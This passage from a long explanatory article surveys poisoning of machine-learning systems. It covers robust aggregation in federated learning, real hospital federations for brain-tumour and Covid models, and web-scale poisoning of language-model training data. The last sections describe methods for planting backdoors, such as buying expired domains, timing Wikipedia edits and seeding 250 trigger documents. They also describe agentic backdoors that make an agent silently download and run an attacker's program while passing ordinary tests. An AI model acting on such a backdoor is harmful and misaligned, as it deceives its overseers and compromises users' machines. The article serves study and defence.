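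But more varied participants can also help. The backdoor weakened as more honest participants had correct pictures of those planes, although it was still fairly strong when they held half of the pictures. This supports the advocates' case for variety, but only under an aggregation rule that lets unusual participants contribute.

*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites work by Touat and colleagues showing that standard robust filtering rules can exclude honest participants with statistically rare data, especially those from minority groups.

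### Who loses in a small hospital network

Most of these experiments used standard datasets divided artificially among many participants. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) instead uses medical data from real institutions, in simulated networks of four or six. It covers heart disease, breast cancer and skin lesions, with each institution in turn as the attacker.

In the heart network, the Swiss hospital had only 30 training patients and the most unusual updates, and the median gave it about half its normal influence. In the skin network, the largest centre had the unusual updates. Giving it less influence helped the smallest centre, whose accuracy rose from 76.6% to 91.3% under one robust rule. The participant that loses influence is therefore the one with unusual updates, which is not always the smallest.

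Giving larger hospitals more weight creates a different danger, because one hospital can control the shared model. A weighted median counts each hospital in proportion to its number of training examples, and the largest skin centre held 53.4% of them. Its update was therefore always the median, so it determined the shared model even when no centre attacked. Accuracy at the second-largest centre fell from 74.3% under a weighted average to 43.1% under the weighted median. When the largest centre attacked, the shared model did little better than guessing.

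Malkani also trained each network again without the attacking hospital, to separate the harm done by the attack from the loss of that hospital's honest data. When the largest skin centre attacked, the unweighted robust rules lost 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points because its data was missing, and only 2.3 to 3.8 because of the attack. The defences had mostly worked, but no aggregation rule can replace missing data, and the six-centre network depended heavily on this centre, which held half the data.

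A defence against a subtle attack could do more harm than having no defence. In the heart network, one attacker kept its changes to the model within the normal spread of the honest hospitals' changes. The worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points when the defence combined the changes by taking their median, and almost nothing when they were simply averaged.

Malkani used simple linear models, so the losses may differ in larger networks. A weighted median is dangerous with any model, because a participant with more than half the weight controls the median.

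### The dispute over realistic attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues object that this kind of research assumes unrealistically powerful attackers. In studies of attacks that only degrade the model, the attacker often controls 20% to 50% of participants. For a keyboard used on a billion phones, controlling 25% would mean controlling 250 million.

They estimate that a realistic attacker could feed bad data to at most 0.1% of phones, and could break into at most 0.01% and control their updates directly. On a network of a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000 phones. At the paper's price of about $25 each, these would cost $2.5 million, not counting the work of hacking them and avoiding detection. Someone who already controlled that many phones could make more money by stealing bank logins.

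Randomly selecting participants also protects the model. In one test, the coordinator chose 50 of 34,000 simulated participants per round. If 0.01% of them were compromised, an attacker would take part in about one round in 200. Under these conditions, norm clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean each kept the loss of accuracy to 1 percentage point or less, even against attacks the researchers had designed to be stronger than earlier ones. Norm clipping needed much less computation than the other two.

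The paper's defence of the plain average is weaker. It reports a loss of about 2 points in one place and 10 in another for the same handwriting test. It also scores each run by the best accuracy the model reached, which may have come before the attacker's first turn. A coordinator who tests every version could keep the best one, but training would still have stopped improving the model.

Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which had an interest in showing that its systems were safe, but their criticism of inflated attacker shares is sound. It does not settle the dispute, because the two sides assume different attacker goals, costs of joining and numbers of participants.

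Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks that lower overall accuracy, and they acknowledge in an appendix that simple mislabelling can insert a backdoor despite current defences. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 8 attackers among 80,000 participants, which is within the range Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, but that test had no defence. With clipping and noise in place, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed to control 5% of the participants in a round, and the attack worked well for only some sentences. Clipping therefore makes a backdoor in a very large phone network much harder to plant. It may not prevent one, since Wang and colleagues found that attackers who rarely took part could still succeed if training went on long enough.

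The cost estimates also assume that the service already blocks Sybil attacks, as Google tries to do with its device check. A permissionless project has no such check, so the limits of 0.1% and 0.01% do not apply. It needs another way to judge contributions, such as the Gauntlet scoring system used in the open training run Covenant-72B.

In a network of six hospitals, a single bad participant is 17% of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a deliberate attack on updates from hospitals and banks is unlikely because these institutions are bound by contracts and have professional IT staff, but they did not test such an attack. Contracts do little to prevent accidents, and Malkani points out that a badly calibrated scanner or mixed-up labels can also produce harmful updates.

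Unrealistic assumptions are a problem for defences as well as attacks. DIPPER Lab, a research group in Ghana, reviewed 140 studies of federated learning on small connected devices. It found that many proposed defences assumed identical devices and perfect network connections.

### Inspecting updates that nobody may see

Secure aggregation protects participants' privacy by revealing only the sum of their updates, but this makes poisoning harder to defend against, because the median, the trimmed mean and Krum need every update separately. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that it also prevents the coordinator from tracing a malicious update to its sender. Participants can clip their own updates before masking them, as Gboard's phones do, but a hacked phone can skip that step.

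Cryptographic proofs are one way to enforce a size limit on updates that the coordinator cannot read. Each participant first makes a cryptographic commitment to its update, which hides the update from everyone else and prevents the participant from changing it later. It then attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the update is within the limit and reveals nothing else about it. The coordinator rejects any participant whose proof fails, checks that the masked updates match the commitments, and adds up the remaining updates.

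This makes clipping enforceable without exposing anyone's update, but every participant has to do extra computing. A malicious update can still be small enough to pass, and Wang and colleagues' attackers deliberately kept their updates below the limit.

With trusted hardware, participants could send encrypted updates to a sealed-off processor like those Google uses to count new words. The processor would decrypt the updates, apply the median or another robust rule, and release only the result. Everyone would have to trust the chip, as with Google's word counts. Krum would still be a poor choice because its result is one participant's complete update, which can reveal that participant's data.

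Neither approach helps the coordinator tell an attacker from an honest participant with unusual data, and both rely on rules that somebody has to write. The survey *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that the coordinator may itself be the attacker. A malicious coordinator could change the participants' weights, give different participants different models, or help one of them plant a backdoor. The survey argues that responding to poisoning requires evidence of who changed what and when, which privacy protections tend to hide. It lists poor scalability and a shortage of verification tools among the unsolved problems.

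### Fine-tuning language models

Federated projects increasingly take a trained language model and adapt it to the participants' data, which is called fine-tuning. Sending changes to billions of parameters would be slow, so many projects use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA keeps the original parameters fixed and represents the change to each large table of numbers as the product of two much thinner tables, A and B. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a participant might send about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

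Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, found a weakness in this shortcut. In the systems they studied, participants submit A and B separately, and the coordinator never checks the product AB, although only the product changes the model. If A and B were single numbers, one honest participant might submit 2 and 0.5 and another 0.5 and 2, so both products would be 1. An attacker could then submit 2 and 2, values that honest participants also used, and get a product of 4.

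The full attack applies this idea to whole tables. Attackers don't need access to the training data or cooperation from each other. Dong and colleagues tested the attack on LLaMA, ChatGLM and GPT-2, and standard anomaly detectors missed it. These models are old by late-2026 standards, but a newer model would not remove the weakness, because it comes from how participants submit their changes.

There is still little evidence about backdoors in this setting. *FedGraph* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes their effect on federated fine-tuning as underexplored. It notes that an attacker can choose the triggers, the proportion of poisoned examples and even which updates to submit. A coordinator that sees each participant's A and B could at least multiply them and inspect the product. Under secure aggregation, it would see only the sum of the As and the sum of the Bs, and could not recover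 any participant's product from them.

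## Hospitals that train and test models without pooling patient data

Malkani's experiments used real medical records but simulated hospital networks. Real hospitals have good reason to train models together, especially for rare diseases. Glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, affects about three people in 100,000, so a single hospital sees too few patients to train a reliable model. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models* (2026), a study of anal cancer, argues that this problem is becoming more common because doctors now divide common cancers into many rarer ones by genetic profile. Privacy law and questions of ownership often prevent hospitals from pooling their records.

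### Outlining brain tumours across 71 sites

The Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative (FeTS), led by the University of Pennsylvania, trains models to outline three regions of glioblastomas on MRI scans. The enhancing tumour is the part that brightens after an injection of contrast dye. The tumour core consists of this part and the dead tissue, and is what surgeons usually remove. The whole tumour also includes the surrounding swelling, which matters for radiotherapy.

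Researchers compare a model's outline with an expert's using the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (model's volume + expert's volume)

If the expert marks 100 small cubes of tissue, the model marks 80, and 72 cubes are marked by both, the score is (2 × 72) / (100 + 80) = 0.80. A perfect match scores 1.

*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (2022) describes the project's first large training run. The run began with a model trained on 231 public cases from 16 sites. The participating sites then trained this model further by federated averaging, and a server in Pennsylvania combined their updates. The researchers stopped after 73 rounds because they had seen no meaningful change since round 42.

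The study drew on 6,314 patients from 71 sites. Forty-nine sites took part in the federated training, 16 had supplied the public cases, and the remaining six, with 590 patients, were used only to test the trained model. Each training site also held back a fifth of its cases for testing.

| Region | Starting model's Dice score | Improvement at training sites | Improvement at the six unseen sites |
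|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour | 0.63 | 27% | 15% |
| Tumour core | 0.62 | 33% | 27% |
| Whole tumour | 0.75 | 16% | 16% |

The paper's abstract gives 23% for the whole tumour, but its detailed results give 16%. The improvement at the unseen sites is the best evidence that training on many hospitals' data made the model more reliable elsewhere.

The starting model was a weak baseline, however, because it had learned from so few cases. The comparison shows that far more data helped, but not that federated training matches training on pooled data. Nobody could test this directly because the hospitals would not pool their scans. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) reports the closest substitute, an earlier simulation by some of the same researchers in which federated training reached 99% of the performance of pooled training.

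Adding more hospitals eventually stopped measurably improving the model. A preliminary model used 2,471 cases from 35 sites, and the final model used more than twice as many cases but was not significantly better on scans from unseen sites. The four largest training sites also each trained a model alone, starting from the same public model. The average of these four models' outputs did about as well as the final model. One likely reason is that the preliminary model already differed from the experts' outlines by no more than experts differ from one another, which left little room for measurable improvement.

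### Sending the models to the patients

Hospitals can also test a finished model without releasing their data. Each hospital runs the model on its own private scans and returns only the scores. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, tested 41 tumour-outlining models this way at 32 institutions on six continents. The test covered 2,625 cases, more than four times as many as the central test set of an earlier contest. Developers had trained all 41 models on pooled public data, so the results apply to distributed testing, not federated training.

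Most of the models did well at most institutions. The best one had a median Dice score above 0.9 at most of them, while the score for agreement between human experts is typically about 0.83. But scores fell at several institutions, most often for the enhancing tumour and the tumour core. Models also failed badly on some individual cases, even at institutions that had contributed other patients' scans to the training data. The best model mistook signs of other diseases for swelling around the tumour, and it missed small patches of enhancing tumour separate from the main one.

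A single curated test set can easily miss such failures. Suppose a model fails on scans from a type of machine that 5% of hospitals use. A test set from eight randomly chosen hospitals has a 66% chance of including no scans from that type of machine. With 32 hospitals, the chance falls to 19%. Eight is a realistic comparison because eight of the 32 institutions came from the earlier contest's test set and the other 24 were new.

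An average score can hide a model's poor performance at one hospital, even when the test set includes that hospital's patients. If the model scores 0.60 on 40 patients from that hospital and 0.90 on the other 960 patients, its overall score is still 0.888. Reporting each hospital's score separately makes the failure obvious.

The results by hospital also showed that the models' errors were correlated. Scores varied much more between hospitals than between the leading models at any one hospital. Most of the models were variants of one design, and all were trained on the same public scans. If the best model does badly at a hospital, the runner-up is therefore unlikely to do much better there.

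Distributed testing is better at showing where a model fails than why. Zenk and colleagues had little information about the patients or scanners behind the low scores, partly because of the same privacy concerns that kept the scans in the hospitals. The test may also have missed some errors, because many of the experts began with outlines drawn by models trained on the same public collection and corrected them. If an expert overlooked a mistake that the tested models also made, the test would have counted it as correct.

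### Predicting who will need oxygen

A second real federation, organised by the chip company NVIDIA during the first year of the Covid pandemic, produced EXAM, a model for hospital emergency departments. It predicts how much help with breathing a patient will need 24 and 72 hours after arriving. Dayan, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, trained it on 16,148 cases from 20 institutions across four continents.

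The model combines a chest X-ray with the patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results to produce a risk score between 0 and 1. In the training data, 0 stood for a patient breathing ordinary air, 0.25 for low-flow oxygen, 0.5 for high-flow oxygen or a breathing mask, 0.75 for a ventilator, and 1 for death. Training took 200 rounds of federated averaging.

The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who needed more intensive treatment than to one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For the 24-hour prediction, a model trained at a single site averaged 0.795 on that site's own test patients, while the shared model averaged 0.920. The shared model did better at all 18 sites where the comparison was possible, by 1 to 33 percentage points.

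Dayan and colleagues also report a 38% improvement in generalisation, but this comparison favours the shared model. They tested single-site models at hospitals whose data had not been used to train them, where the average AUC was 0.667. The shared model scored 0.920 at hospitals that had supplied other patients' data for its training.

Three hospitals outside the federation provided a better test of generalisation. The shared model's average AUC there was 0.944 for the 24-hour prediction and 0.924 for the 72-hour one. At the largest of the three, it identified 95% of the patients who would be on a ventilator or dead within 24 hours, and wrongly flagged about 12% of the others. But all three hospitals are in Massachusetts, and the same ethics board covered them and five of the training hospitals, so their results are weak evidence of how EXAM would perform in a country that took no part.

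The training labels recorded the oxygen that patients received, which was not always what they needed. Early in the pandemic, many hospitals gave high-flow oxygen as a precaution, so the model may have learned to predict some of this precautionary use. A larger federation would not necessarily fix this problem. When the paper appeared, no regulator had approved EXAM, and Dayan and colleagues said it should be used only for research.

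### How many federations are real

FeTS and EXAM are unusual because they actually trained models across separate institutions. *Federated machine learning in healthcare*, a 2024 systematic review in *Cell Reports Medicine*, found that only 5.2% of studies involved real clinical application. The rest were mostly proofs of concept or simulations on data already gathered in one place.

More recent reviews of particular fields have similar findings. Shi and colleagues reviewed 68 cancer-imaging studies. Six used real distributed training, and 12 tested the model on outside data. In 36, the only privacy measure was keeping the data local, which is weak protection because model updates can reveal the records they were computed from. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, found that most of 22 heart-disease studies used old records, often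 from public datasets or simulated hospitals.

Simulations are useful for comparing methods. One part of the FeTS contest simulated 23 institutions on a single machine and let teams choose which ones trained in each round. The largest institutions were the slowest because they had the most scans to process. Several teams found that using only some institutions per round sped up training without making the model worse. But the simulation could not show whether a real hospital's firewall would block the software or whether its lawyers would sign the agreement.

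Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, propose that every paper state in one sentence how real its federation was. Their scale, FLASH, copies the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, which make it harder for a manufacturer to describe driver assistance as full autonomy.

| Level | Where the data are | How training works |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No federation | At one institution | Ordinary training |
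| 1: Simulated | In one dataset, split artificially | One server imitates several sites |
| 2: Enhanced simulated | Collected from several institutions, then pooled and divided again | One server imitates the original sites |
| 3: Real-world | At separate institutions | Staff set up and run each site under individual agreements |
| 4: Enhanced real-world | At separate institutions, in standard formats | People start the training, and software combines the updates |
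| 5: Autonomous | In live clinical systems | Training continues without human intervention |

The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3, where training first crosses from one institution to another. FeTS's 2022 training run and EXAM fit Level 3, while the simulated part of the FeTS contest fits Level 2.

The scale would make exaggerated claims easier to spot, and a one-sentence declaration takes authors almost no effort. However, it grades how a project trains its model, not whether the model works or has ever helped a patient. EXAM would reach Level 3 even though it was a research tool without regulatory approval. The highest level is also not obviously the best, because a Level 5 system would keep learning from faulty records with nobody checking them, and such records were common in FeTS.

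### What it costs to cooperate

Federated learning still requires negotiation with hospitals, even though patient records don't move. In the 2022 FeTS run, security officers at the hospitals interviewed the organisers and reviewed the software before any training began. Each hospital's ethics board also had to approve the use of its data. *OpenFL* (Foley, Sheller and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software behind FeTS made these reviews easier. All participants receive the code and agree on a training plan in advance, and the server can then assign their machines only the tasks in that plan. Hospitals therefore have much more say over training than the owners of the phones that train Google's keyboard.

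Research papers often neglect the governance of a federation. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* (Mir, Abbas and Lee, 2026) found that only 16 of 38 studies discussed governance, even though the review had selected studies that addressed ethical questions.

**Agreeing on what to label** took a lot of work. Outlines are only useful for training if every hospital draws them by the same rules. FeTS gave its participants a written protocol, examples of common mistakes, software for preparing scans and live training sessions. An organiser of the later contest still found major errors in 125 (10.4%) of 1,201 test cases from 16 institutions. Some had empty or very noisy outlines. In 43 cases, experts had marked blood as enhancing tumour, probably because both look bright on the same scan. Removing the faulty cases did not significantly change the contest's results, but the training data contained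 similar errors, so the models may have learned to make them too.

Computers vary more across real hospitals than in simulations. The 2022 training run required a graphics processor with at least 11 gigabytes of memory, and most participants used a dedicated workstation. In the contest, some hospitals did not allow Docker, the standard tool for packaging the models, so the organisers converted every submission to another format. Several hospitals also had processors that could not run some of the older models. Because of technical problems, five of the 32 institutions tested only some of the models.

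**Finding faults in data that the organisers could not see** was harder still. They had to rely on log files, emails and video calls. The main bottleneck was communication between people rather than computing. Setting up all the sites took several weeks, while running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics processor.

The organisers of the 2022 model discovered the faulty outlines at Site 48 only after training had ended. They had looked for data errors by watching the model's overall score, and Site 48 had only 46 cases, too few to lower that score noticeably. The shared model improved steadily despite the errors, but a large hospital with the same fault would have had much more influence on it. The researchers recommend automatic alerts when the model scores badly at one site.

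Such alerts would help, because the lowest-scoring fifth of cases in the contest contained 54% of those with major labelling errors. But correctly labelled scans of unusual patients can also score low, so someone at the hospital still has to look at the scans.

The work required depends heavily on the task. EXAM's organisers recruited institutions between March and May 2020, began preparing data in June and released the model by the end of October. They could move quickly because the labels came from treatment records, so experts didn't have to label images by hand. They also made little attempt to standardise the data, and the model still worked well. Once a network exists, later projects can reuse its software and agreements, although changes in staff or equipment at any hospital can interrupt those projects.

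### Which hospitals benefited

*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared federated models with models trained on each hospital's own data, using the records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. The substantial gains were mostly in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. On average, federated training raised the AUC of a small neural network by 0.06, but raised that of logistic regression, a simple statistical method that needs less data, by only 0.002.

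EXAM's results also suggest that a small hospital gains more from joining a federation than from borrowing a model trained at a larger hospital. At one site with 346 cases, the shared model had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on three 72-hour predictions. The site's own model had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.93, and models from five Boston-area sites did no better than it on average.

Large hospitals had less to gain, and joining can occasionally produce a worse model. In a study of two South Korean emergency departments covered by Li and colleagues, the local model's AUC was 0.910 and the federated model's was 0.896. Another study they covered predicted deaths after heart-valve procedures at 16 Dutch hospitals. Local models had an average AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.67 for the federated model and 0.68 for a model trained on pooled data. Federated training therefore achieved most of the small gain from pooling.

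Hospitals outside a federation can also benefit. In a German study of melanoma described by Shi and colleagues, six university hospitals supplied microscope images from 923 patients. On patients from the participating hospitals, the federated model was 86% accurate, compared with 90% for a model trained on pooled data. On outside patients, the two were almost equal, at 91.3% and 90.5%.

The evidence supports the advocates' claim that varied data makes models more reliable, most clearly for hospitals that have little data or took no part in training. It does not show that each additional hospital improves reliability. FeTS found no significant average gain from its last 30 training sites, though unusual patients could still have benefited.

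A good average across hospitals doesn't show whether the model is safe to use at a particular one. Zenk and colleagues conclude that current tumour models may need adapting to each institution before widespread use. Adapting a model requires enough correctly labelled local cases to test it, and the hospitals that gain most from federation are the least likely to have them. EXAM's largest improvement, from 0.542 to 0.875, was at its smallest site. Dayan and colleagues list only 24 cases there, so the test set contained about five patients.

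## Web text that anyone can write

Language models learn mostly from web pages. Unlike the hospitals in a federation, which each sign an agreement, the millions of people who wrote those pages never agreed to contribute and never had to pass any check. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new crawl of roughly two billion pages each month. FineWeb, a cleaned-up collection of English text from that archive, contains more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

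The usual reason for not worrying about bad contributors is dilution. With so many authors, one person's errors and lies are a tiny share of the text, and everyone else's writing outweighs them. *Data Poison in LLMs*, from heise online, repeats the popular comparison of poisoning AI data to "peeing in the ocean".

The argument is roughly right for a model's overall quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) compared language models trained on partly corrupted text with matching models trained on clean text. The corrupted models predicted clean text worse, by about C × ε^a, where ε is the corrupted share and C and a are positive numbers that vary with model size and training length. A smaller share therefore does less damage. But an attacker usually wants something more specific than a slightly worse model.

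### Getting into the dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could make sure that poisoned material ends up in a dataset. Both exploit a delay between checking a page and copying it.

Large image datasets often contain web addresses and captions but not the images themselves, because of storage costs and copyright. Anyone training on the dataset downloads the images from those addresses, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one controls every image listed under it. In 2023, control of 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 images, would have cost $60 a year. Researchers bought several expired domains and logged the requests without supplying any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

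An attacker can do damage with far fewer images. In a private test, the researchers replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's images, or 0.00025% of them, and trained a model on the altered dataset. The attack worked 60% of the time, making the model mislabel a chosen picture.

The other method exploits Wikipedia's snapshots. Developers train on these copies of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia made twice a month by copying articles in a predictable order. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit made just before an article is copied stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, and a median of 8.2% in other languages. They acknowledge that bans and limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker below those figures.

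They found no sign that anyone had used the expired-domain method. The one suspicious domain they turned up was serving advertisements.

Six datasets have since adopted the proposed remedy for changed images, which is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, so a downloader can reject any file that differs from the original. But websites often resize or recompress their pictures, which also changes the hash. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the original images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

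For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators undo bad edits. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

Most web pages have neither a trusted original nor a moderator. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would reach a training dataset. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those got through the quality filters. Multiplying the three gives

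0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

That is small, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset whose filters the researchers used. At this rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset, which is feasible with automated commenting software. The researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them, so the estimate may not account for some websites' defences against spam.

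### Why 250 documents can be enough

The figure of 250 comes from an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise.

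The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

| Model size | Training text | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

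If poisoning required a fixed share of the training data, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the larger model as thoroughly as the smaller one. In a dataset the size of FineWeb, that share would be more than 300,000 documents. If poisoning instead requires a fixed number of documents, a bigger dataset is no harder to poison, and it gives the attacker more places to publish. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough at FineWeb's full size.

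The likely explanation is that ordinary pages almost never contain the trigger, so they can't counteract what the poisoned pages teach the model about what should follow it. The Southwest Airlines backdoor in federated learning lasted for a similar reason. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may cancel out any dilution that does occur.

They saw the same pattern with a backdoor that switches a model from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the fine-tuning attack.

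These results have limits. The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, but producing it is a simple, low-stakes behaviour. A model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. The models trained from scratch did not go through post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Further training on clean text also weakened the German backdoor. In its account of the study, Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any page into the dataset, since someone who could guarantee one page could make it longer.

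### Do backdoors survive later training?

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the missing stages. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned web text. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur on Anthropic's own machines, so the attacker would not have to plant anything after training.

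The backdoor survived with 0.1% of the text poisoned. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the prompt as a success if the agent ran the command at least once. The largest model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. Without the trigger, the agents almost never ran the command and were as capable as unpoisoned ones, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor.

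However, 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, using a string of rare characters as the trigger. The attack's success rate on the largest model fell from 20% to 1.4%, in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250. An amount of poisoned text that reliably makes a model produce gibberish therefore barely taught this one to run a command. The 250-document result does not establish a general threshold for planting harmful behaviour.

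Graf and colleagues tested whether comments could make a model favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They added short texts favouring one company to the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Here too, the number of poisoned tokens seems to have mattered more than their share. About 260,000 of them shifted the smallest model's preference by 9.5 percentage points. About 280,000 shifted a model eleven times larger by 11.1 points, although their share of its training text was only a tenth as large. Ordinary web pages also discuss Boeing and Airbus, so a lack of competing text probably does not fully explain this result.

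Fine-tuning on clean conversations then removed most of the effect. In the largest model, shifts of 11 to 19 points shrank to about 2 or 3. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models ran the attacker's command more often. The results may differ because the models had learned different things. Clean conversations can easily shift a mild preference between companies, but they never contain the trigger, so nothing in them trains a model to stop responding to it.

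### Propaganda written for AI systems

The best-known attempt to influence AI through web text is the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Few people seem to visit the sites. The Decoder reports that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which fits the suspicion that the articles are meant for software.

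In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. Meduza (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their responses. The Alliance for Securing Democracy describes this as propaganda entering the chatbots' training data. But NewsGuard wrote of "retrieved data", meaning pages that a chatbot finds by searching the web while it answers. Its test could not show whether the narratives came from training data or from web searches.

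When a model searches the web live, one page can sway its answer if nothing better covers the topic, but the developer can block the website the same day. A claim the model learned in training is much harder to remove, and removing it may require training the model again.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found direct evidence that search results can change models' answers. They gave models articles from state media and asked about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards the claims of the country the articles came from, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners.

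There is less evidence about training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned these articles, because the training data for the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023, so it tested older propaganda instead. Given the first sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model could not reproduce text from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites.

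DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The RT article very probably got past Meta's filters, but a model can recite an article without treating its claims as true. The failure to recite Doppelgänger's pages doesn't prove that Meta excluded them either, since models don't memorise all their training data. Work by Waight and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite, provides better evidence of an effect on models' opinions. It found that models became more favourable to the Chinese government after further training on Chinese state-coordinated media.

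The dilution argument also assumes that other authors keep contributing. State media made up only 0.19% of the English pages Li and colleagues examined in 2025, but within that share, the proportion from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump came mainly because independent outlets blocked web crawlers while controlled ones mostly did not. These figures apply 2025 judgements of each outlet's independence to every year. With 2022 judgements, the proportion rises from 33% to 82%.

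Some languages have little other text to dilute state media. State media supply 17.8% of Uyghur web pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, and controlled outlets produce more than half of the state media pages in each language.

### Bringing back a gatekeeper

**Filtering** removes suspicious pages before training, but if a small, fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model, even a good filter may miss too many. Suppose an attacker gets 10,000 poisoned pages into a crawl and the filter catches 95% of them. The remaining 500 are twice the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. A stricter filter can also reject more legitimate pages, and wrongly rejecting even 1% of a billion pages discards ten million.

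*TraceGuard* (2026) builds a filter around the patterns that poisoned examples share. Attackers cannot easily avoid such patterns, because the model would not learn the intended behaviour without them, but the patterns need not be obvious. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz et al. (2026) poisoned less than 0.005% of a model's training tokens and taught it a secret that never appeared in the text, so searching the dataset for the secret would have found nothing. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) presents another attack that can survive defences applied to the data.

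Blocking known propaganda sites is easier, but their claims also appear in sources that developers trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia's references and in the notes that users of X add to misleading posts. The developers of the TildeOpen language model went further and filtered Russian-language text by topic. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's on subjects such as LGBT rights. Their reasoning is sound, since adding more authors cannot correct a bias that the law imposes on all of them. However, filtering by topic also lets one developer decide which political views the model can learn from Russian text.

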